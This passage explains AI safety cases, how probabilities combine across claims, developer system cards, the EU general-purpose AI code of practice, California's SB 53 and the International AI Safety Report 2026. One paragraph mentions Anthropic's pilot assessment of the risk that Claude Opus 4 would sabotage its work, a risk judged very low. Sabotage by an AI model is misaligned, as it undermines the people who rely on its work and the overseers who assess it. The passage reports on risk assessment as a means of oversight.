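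### Safety cases and official assessments

For AI systems in use today, developers and governments rely on arguments and test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. Researchers have drafted safety cases for advanced AI. In some they argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, and in others that safeguards would stop it.

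A safety case can include a proved bound as one of its claims, but its conclusion also depends on the other claims. If the conclusion rests on five claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. If the 2% figure is an expert's judgement, the 10% figure also depends on that judgement.

System cards, which developers publish with new models, mostly report test results and the developer's conclusions from them. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model and judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic based this judgment on several kinds of evidence but did not prove a numerical bound on the risk.

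Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 requires a provable bound on harm. The EU code, published in 2025, asks developers to estimate severe risks, but they can use a probability distribution, a score or a qualitative description. SB 53, passed the same year, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

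The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, gives governments a review of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards. It warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how systems behave in use. Neither the report nor the system cards give a proved probability of harm for any system.
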